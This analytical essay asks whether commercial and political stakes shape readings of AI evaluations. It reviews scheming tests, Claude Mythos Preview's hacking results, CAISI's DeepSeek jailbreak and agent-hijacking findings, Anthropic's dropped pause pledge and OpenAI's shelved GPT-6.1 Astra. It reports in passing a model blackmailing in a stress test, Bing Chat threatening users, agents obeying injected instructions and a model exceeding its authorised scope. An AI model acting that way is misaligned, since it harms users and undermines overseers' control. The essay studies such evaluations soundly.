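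Researchers who run scheming tests accepted some of the criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research felt that critics were lumping his work in with weaker studies, and AISI had indeed credited his experiment with a "strong control condition". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said that his team had presented the blackmail result prominently as a stress test, and that researchers were not necessarily to blame when others misinterpreted it. This defence is fair to the written study, but it is less persuasive given that the lead author wanted to shock people. Researchers can also argue that a single example is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, but they need controls to say how likely the behaviour is.

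Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, finds the paper's main recommendations hard to dispute. He also took part in a review of 445 AI evaluations on many subjects, which found that they often left concepts undefined and claimed more than the evidence justified. People who test a model's general skills have no particular reason to make it look dangerous, so weak methods can have causes other than worry about AI. The Center for AI Safety, in *ML Safety Newsletter 15*, considers some of AISI's criticism unfair, but warns that policymakers and others may dismiss scheming research as advocacy unless its methods improve.

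### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reports that the company thought the model was too good at finding unknown security flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Restricting a product usually reduces sales, so the decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, though exclusivity also attracts attention.

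Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, saw the warnings about Mythos Preview as a publicity strategy. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he notes that several of Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI in 2019, when it held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous and released it later. He calls this routine "scare, hype, release". Leicht had predicted that critics would discount new warnings because models that caused concern earlier did no great harm. This history is a good reason to want independent tests, but it cannot show what Mythos Preview can do.

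AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

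AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares Mythos Preview with earlier models. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

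In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to a different graph, METR's time horizon for software tasks. He called METR's standard, success in half of attempts, a low bar and pointed out that the graph covers only software. Relying on a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, he added that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 40 benchmarks into a single score.

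| Measure | What it covers | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's time horizon | Hacking tasks, 80% success | Well above the earlier trend |
| METR's time horizon | Software tasks, 50% success | About 16 hours, near the limit of the test |
| Naam's estimate on the public ECI | More than 40 benchmarks | Close to trend |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | The company's set of benchmarks | Much faster progress than before |

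AISI and Marcus were therefore reading different evidence, and both could be right. A large improvement in hacking might barely change an index built from dozens of other tests. Marcus's complaint about the 50 percent threshold also doesn't apply to AISI's trend, which uses an 80 percent threshold.

AISI's result also has weaknesses. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they were too easy to show its limit. These weaknesses make the size of the jump uncertain, but they give no reason to think there was no jump.

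The two versions of the ECI, by contrast, rest on the same evidence. A reader commenting on a post by the writer Benjamin Todd explains that Naam converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. On Anthropic's scale, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

The choice of comparison can produce this kind of difference. Suppose the industry's best models improve by 14 points a year, and one company's best model is 3 points below that trend line. If the company releases a model on the line two months later, it has gained about 5.3 points over its previous best. That gain would take about four and a half months at the industry's pace, but it only brings the company level with the industry trend.

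Mistakes may also have contributed. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Naam used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the conversion, and that at least one score on his chart looks wrong. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump on its own scale.

"On trend" is less reassuring than it sounds. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the public index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that the same index gave him "a sense of vertigo". Marcus has argued for years that language models alone will not be enough, but he and Clark do not contradict each other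 here. Clark is reacting to how steep the line is, and Marcus to the lack of an upward bend. The line may also overstate general progress, since Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's own figures. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, compared the model's 83.1 percent on a security benchmark with its predecessor's 66.6 percent and saw "solid incremental progress". One could equally say that failures fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. *Against credulous AI hype* makes a stronger objection to a widely repeated comparison, in which Mythos Preview turned Firefox flaws into working attacks 72 percent of the time and its predecessor 1 percent. The test left out critical parts of the browser's defences, which is a good reason not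 to expect 72 percent success against real users. But both models had the same advantage, so the objection does not explain the gap between them.

In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, security researcher Schneier claims that many smaller models are just as capable. Stephenson Harwood reports that Yann LeCun, whose company is developing an alternative to large language models, made a similar point and dismissed the reaction as "drama". Marcus was more careful in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, writing that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work "in a simplified preparation". The simplification may matter a great deal, because much of the work of finding a flaw is narrowing down where it might be.

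Later evidence from outside the tests favours those who took the model seriously. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious security flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This figure does not measure successful attacks. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to find and fix flaws, but other models and more searching may explain part of the rise.

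### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, with four American models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had inserted into their work.

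The report found that DeepSeek lagged behind American AI and had poor security. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Both findings suited him, since the lag supported his claim that American AI dominates and the poor security gave customers a reason to buy American. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, the lag makes the poor security less alarming, because a weaker model can do less harm when its safeguards fail.

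AISI treated open-weight models as a more general problem. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put them roughly four to eight months behind the best closed models. On that estimate, a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model would soon appear in open models that anyone can download, whichever country developed them.

DeepSeek had conceded much of the security finding before CAISI published it. In a paper in *Nature* that September, the company described its R1 model's built-in safety as moderate and acknowledged that users could get round the safeguards or train them away. It also claimed that adding a separate filtering system made the model much safer. CAISI had downloaded the weights and run them on its own servers. Both accounts could be true, because DeepSeek's own service may refuse requests that a downloaded copy answers.

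Eric Hartford, an American developer who makes versions of open-weight models that rarely refuse requests, was much more hostile to the report. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), he attacked it as political. He pointed out that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code, and that people who run the model on their own computers send no data to China. These points are good answers to a fear of spying, but they don't address the finding about hijacked agents, which could harm a user wherever the model runs. He could have said more about the 94 percent figure, which matters less for open-weight models than it seems to, because a determined attacker can train the safeguards out of gpt-oss as well.

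How often the models comply and how far they lag are factual questions, and outsiders can check the results for DeepSeek's models more easily than those for the closed American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. That count is factual too, but it depends on which statements the testers chose. Whether companies should avoid the models is a policy question that depends partly on price. CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but prices change quickly, and a company that runs the weights itself has different costs.

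### Surveys of risk judgements by employer

These disputes involve a few outspoken people, so a survey comparing people in companies, universities, governments and campaign groups would be better evidence of a general pattern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited a suitable sample of 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds in late 2025, and after each round they could see one another's ratings and reasons and revise their own. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before.

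The article does not break these ratings down by employer. Saeri and colleagues report them only in aggregate, which they say limits how much individual interests can influence the results. Averaging reduces the effect of one person's stake, but it would not remove a bias that most of the panel shared. The article's comparisons between "sectors" are about which industries are vulnerable to AI, not where the experts work.

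A breakdown by employer might not have shown much. The experts rated only risks they knew about, and one risk had only 34 ratings, so four employer groups would have averaged fewer than nine each. Some experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be unusually worried about AI.

No survey seems to have tested whether people with different employers read the same AI evaluation report differently. On a related question, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that American AI experts at universities were less confident than those at private companies that companies would develop AI responsibly. This finding measures trust in companies rather than how people read test results, and people who distrust AI companies may choose not to work for them.

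## Do the older accounts apply to AI evaluations?

Without a survey of how people with different employers read the same results, those who suspect that stakes shape the readings mostly argue from history. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare calls for more evidence about AI with the way tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation. Their quiz gives readers three quotations that warn against acting on uncertain evidence and are hard to tell apart, since the subject is blanked out where it would give the answer away. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill.

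The AI case does resemble the older ones, but people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right. By 1965 researchers had been counting smokers' deaths for over a decade, whereas the AI letter concerned mass casualties that had not happened. CFCs in 1974 are a closer precedent, because Molina and Rowland predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had measured it, and some of DuPont's early doubts were reasonable.

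### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others. The article argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. One of them was Meta's vice president for AI research.

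The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the ties do not explain the argument very well. Twelve other people signed it, and Casper and colleagues do not make the same complaint about them. Bommasani's group has since listed many of its members' company ties. It has also cited, as a warning, the tobacco industry's use of inconclusive studies. It has asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect independent researchers from legal threats. A group that wanted only to delay regulation would have little reason to propose these measures.

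Casper and colleagues want much the same things, and they draw a distinction that clears up part of the dispute. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with a model, while *process* regulation governs how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and a rule that packets must list the ingredients is process regulation. Ignorance about a risk can justify waiting before banning something, but it is a reason to adopt, straight away, rules that produce information. They list 15 such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

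This distinction also gives a rough test of sincerity. Someone who asks for more evidence but opposes every rule that would produce it is behaving as we would expect of someone with a stake in the outcome. The test is rough because reporting rules cost money and can lead to stricter rules later, so a person who sincerely wants more evidence might still oppose them. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list, and that if new information persuades a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended.

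The tobacco comparison is now so common that people can use it in place of an argument. Snowdon (2025), in *The Playbook*, a pamphlet from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, complains that the folk memory of a "tobacco playbook" has taken on a life of its own. He has a point. The tobacco companies' own research contradicted what they told the public, and a critic who invokes them should be able to show something similar. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* points to a lack of information about AI rather than a similar contradiction. AI companies do a large share of the research on the safety of their own products and have become less open about the results. That is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show what the companies know.

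### Tests as advertising, rules and evidence

The comparison with tobacco is about companies that dispute other people's findings. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, worry more about the tests themselves. Companies use the tests to market a model and offer them as a way to govern it, while politicians cite the results for and against regulation. A company that designs a test for one of these purposes will affect the other two.

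One argument is that AI tests derive their authority from technical standards. To engineers, a standard is a procedure that experts in the subject have agreed on and a recognised body has published. In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then test products against it. In AI the tests came first, and policymakers often treat them as if they were the standard. There is little agreement on which test to use for which purpose, so developers can choose the ones that suit them.

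Abdu and Jacobs support this mostly with examples of how companies and officials talk. For instance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aeroplanes, and that governments should fund research on measurement. They take this as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei does not ask for a delay in the passage they quote, and someone who wanted strict rules soon would also want better tests. Showing that developers choose tests strategically would require comparing all the tests they ran with the ones they reported.

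Abdu and Jacobs propose agreeing on standards before writing tests, with experts on each type of harm and the affected public taking part. This would help, but it would also move the dispute to the earlier stage of setting standards. Shell, for example, was proposing a standard when it demanded evidence of tumours in two species other than the mouse. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that powerful companies have backed complicated standards to keep out competitors.

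Leicht also argues that evaluators should demand that the developer stop the release if their results reveal a serious danger now. If the results only indicate where the technology is heading, he thinks the presentation is too dramatic. He suggests that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and state whether it concerns the present model or the trend. Outsiders could then check later who had been right. A vague warning is compatible with almost any outcome, so people with opposite stakes can each use it.

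### How AI differs from the older cases

An AI developer often builds a model, tests it and decides what the results mean. Shell also tested its own pesticides, but American officials reached their own verdict. An AI developer's stake can therefore influence more of the steps, which gives more reason to suspect that it has. The best way to check that suspicion is to have a second party with a different stake read the same results, but often no such party has access to them. Outside testers such as AISI and METR provide some of this check for the models they are allowed to examine.

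AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, can gain from alarming readings of the evidence. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that they have reversed the tobacco strategy by talking about future catastrophe to distract politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to present themselves as the only ones who can control the technology. He points out that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them then observed one. The timing is suggestive, but we would also expect it if the release of powerful models had frightened people. Executives who sincerely wanted everyone to pause might still have refused to pause alone.

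If denying danger and proclaiming it both count as signs of self-interest, no company statement could count against the explanation. A narrower, testable version would predict that companies play down harms they could be sued for now and play up more distant ones. Kayser-Bril reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. That fits the prediction, although the case was about social media. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for hacking fits less well, because the danger was in a model OpenAI was about to sell, and the company's first warning had led it to pause some of its own work.

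Developers replace their models within months. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk and found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Doubts about old results are therefore often justified, so a company's doubts are weaker evidence that its stake influenced its reading. Quick replacement also makes delay more valuable. A tobacco company needed decades of doubt to protect its product, while an AI developer may need only a few months of doubt before the disputed model is obsolete. A single case is hard to test because the evidence changes with each model, but frequent releases would let a historian look for a pattern, such as a company whose models repeatedly come out just below the threshold that would be most expensive for it to cross.

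Companies withhold some results because they could help an attacker. A company might keep quiet about how to make a pathogen to protect either security or profit, so outsiders cannot test which motive explains the secrecy. The motive is easier to test when publishing would not endanger anyone. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Such a report would probably not have helped anyone build a weapon, so embarrassment is a more likely reason for withholding it. Even a court order might not reveal much, because lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products.

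Finally, there are few recorded disasters to check predictions against. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless without such data. Casper and colleagues reply with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it broke up in 1986. Nine safe flights are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per flight, which supports their reply, but they give no reason to believe that the rate is high. Without a record of harm, people have to rely on their prior beliefs, which differ widely even among people with no stake. This weakens the argument that interests explain why people read the evidence differently, because disagreement alone is not evidence of bias. Hacking is a partial exception,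 since security researchers can count attacks and flaws.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic now promises to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, but treats many stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt those if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The old policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote that few people seem to have noticed. It allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass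 one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. To illustrate the third, it cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible".

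Only the first of these reasons concerns how to read evidence, and it doesn't support dropping the pledge. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well pause until it can. The decision depends much more on the prediction that less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic stopped. That may be true, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic to believe.

The timing supports the explanation from self-interest. Anthropic says that it met the earlier requirements at reasonable cost, and it changed the policy before reaching the levels where the cost would rise sharply. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost. But Williams and Freund, who don't share Anthropic's stake, disliked the new policy at first and then came to agree with most of the justification. They still think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if only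 collective action can solve the problem.

One of the company's arguments is itself an interest explanation. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. If so, the new policy should make Anthropic's readings more candid and make it quicker to declare a threshold crossed when the evidence is mixed. Its 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 does not clearly support this prediction. Anthropic was cautious about known weapons in that report, but it had been just as cautious under the old policy. It judged that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons, and it had reworded that threshold in May. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July, so anyone checking the prediction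 will have to allow for changes to the thresholds.

Better evidence would come from records of what Anthropic's staff expected when they began to redraft the policy. If they knew a particular model would soon force a pause, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. It would also help to know when the people behind the change formed their views. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at the company when it made the original commitments and considers that whole approach a mistake. If he thought so before he joined, his job cannot be the reason.

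Anthropic's response to a binding rule for all developers would also help show why it gave up its pledge. If it did so only because others had not made one, it should welcome the rule. But a company can also support a general rule because it expects to do well under it, as DuPont's support for a CFC treaty illustrates.

### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model than GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier that month. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer that shelves a release loses sales and may lose customers to competitors, so the obvious explanation is that OpenAI believed the test results.

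The decision is evidence of sincerity, but an executive who cared only about long-term profit might have made the same choice. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, since a business that gives it access to its files could lose them. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after AI agents had attacked real organisations that summer.

OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, although it believed the model had passed its highest threshold for hacking. If OpenAI had simply become nervous about publicity, it would probably have held back GPT-6 Astra too. The evidence gives a reason for treating the two models differently, because a filter can block requests for help with an attack but is less useful against a model that does things nobody asked for. This favours the evidential explanation, although the pressure on OpenAI may also have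 grown in the weeks between the two decisions.

A company that acts on its test results would also hold back a model that is safe for customers but dangerous to outsiders, such as one that gives excellent, obedient help with designing a pathogen, while a company protecting its product's reputation would have less reason to. To distinguish these two explanations, it would also help to know whether OpenAI decided before the tests what result would stop the release, and whether it later releases the model with better scores or only with better publicity.

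People tend to attribute decisions they dislike to money and decisions they like to evidence. Critics of Anthropic's change and admirers of OpenAI's caution should apply the same tests to both. Based on public information, OpenAI's decision fits an explanation based on evidence somewhat better than Anthropic's does, mainly because OpenAI acted against an obvious commercial interest.

### Ways to limit the influence of stakes

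Each of the main proposals would close off one way for a stake to affect a reading, and each leaves another open.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Deciding what a result means after seeing it | Rewriting the threshold |
| Evaluators the developer does not pay | Pleasing a client | Control over access and publication |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Hiding unwelcome results | Coming to share the company's outlook |
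| Audits required by law | Abandoning a voluntary promise | Lobbying over the rules |
| Joint studies by opponents | Attacking the method afterwards | Disagreement over how much risk to accept |

Thresholds work best when they rest on something easy to measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The amount used is hard to dispute once training is done, but it is a poor guide to danger. The thresholds they list range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, and some researchers want to revise the figure every couple of months as methods improve. Casper and colleagues reasonably defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake only creates some unnecessary paperwork. A ban would be better based on the dangerous capability itself, but measuring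 that again leaves room for judgement. Whatever the measure, someone other than the developer should have to approve changes to it.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti to work backwards from a test that would persuade almost everyone, such as a randomised trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with AI. Hong's trial came close to this, but its intervals were so wide that both sides could keep their views. To persuade them, such a trial would also need many more participants or easier tasks.

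Changing who pays evaluators would help with a different problem, their own conflicts of interest. Leicht recommends that they work as ordinary technical contractors for governments or civil-society groups that have no stake in the evaluation business, and stay out of campaigns to make evaluations mandatory. He cites Dan Hendrycks, a Californian safety researcher who helped draft the state's AI bill, SB 1047, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it reduced support for the bill. His plan would not stop a developer from refusing access, and a government that commissions tests may also want a particular answer. Bramoullé and Orset's independent funding agency, paid for by a levy on all developers, might be a safer client than a government or a civil-society group.

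Embedded evaluators could see results that never reach a published report. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept them, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These promises go beyond Anthropic's February policy. According to Williams and Freund, that policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the model could take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams and the company has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic also appoints the reviewers. Evaluators who spend months inside a company may start to see things its way, as MacKenzie felt obliged to the weapons designers who had talked to him. Short terms and a right to publish without the company's consent would reduce this risk.

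A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did, so a legal requirement is more binding. Illinois's SB 315 takes this approach by requiring audits. Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025 and found that none fully required independent risk assessments, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly did. An audit law should not require more than the tests can show. AISI has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe, so it would be more realistic for auditors to check whether a developer ran adequate tests and reported them honestly. Legal consequences would also give developers a stronger reason to attack the tests, as chemical companies attacked the studies behind the EPA's rules.

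Of these remedies, only joint studies deal directly with disagreement about what a result means. Suppose a sceptic gives a 0.1 probability that a model could seriously help an attacker, and a worried colleague gives 0.5. Before running a trial, they agree that a particular result would be nine times as likely if the model could help as if it could not. If they get that result, their probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.9. Without the agreement, the sceptic could decide afterwards that the result was only twice as likely, and move only to 0.18. People with opposite stakes also have good reason to look for flaws in each other's half of the design. A new model may appear before such a study ends, but the opponents could reuse the agreed design to test it.
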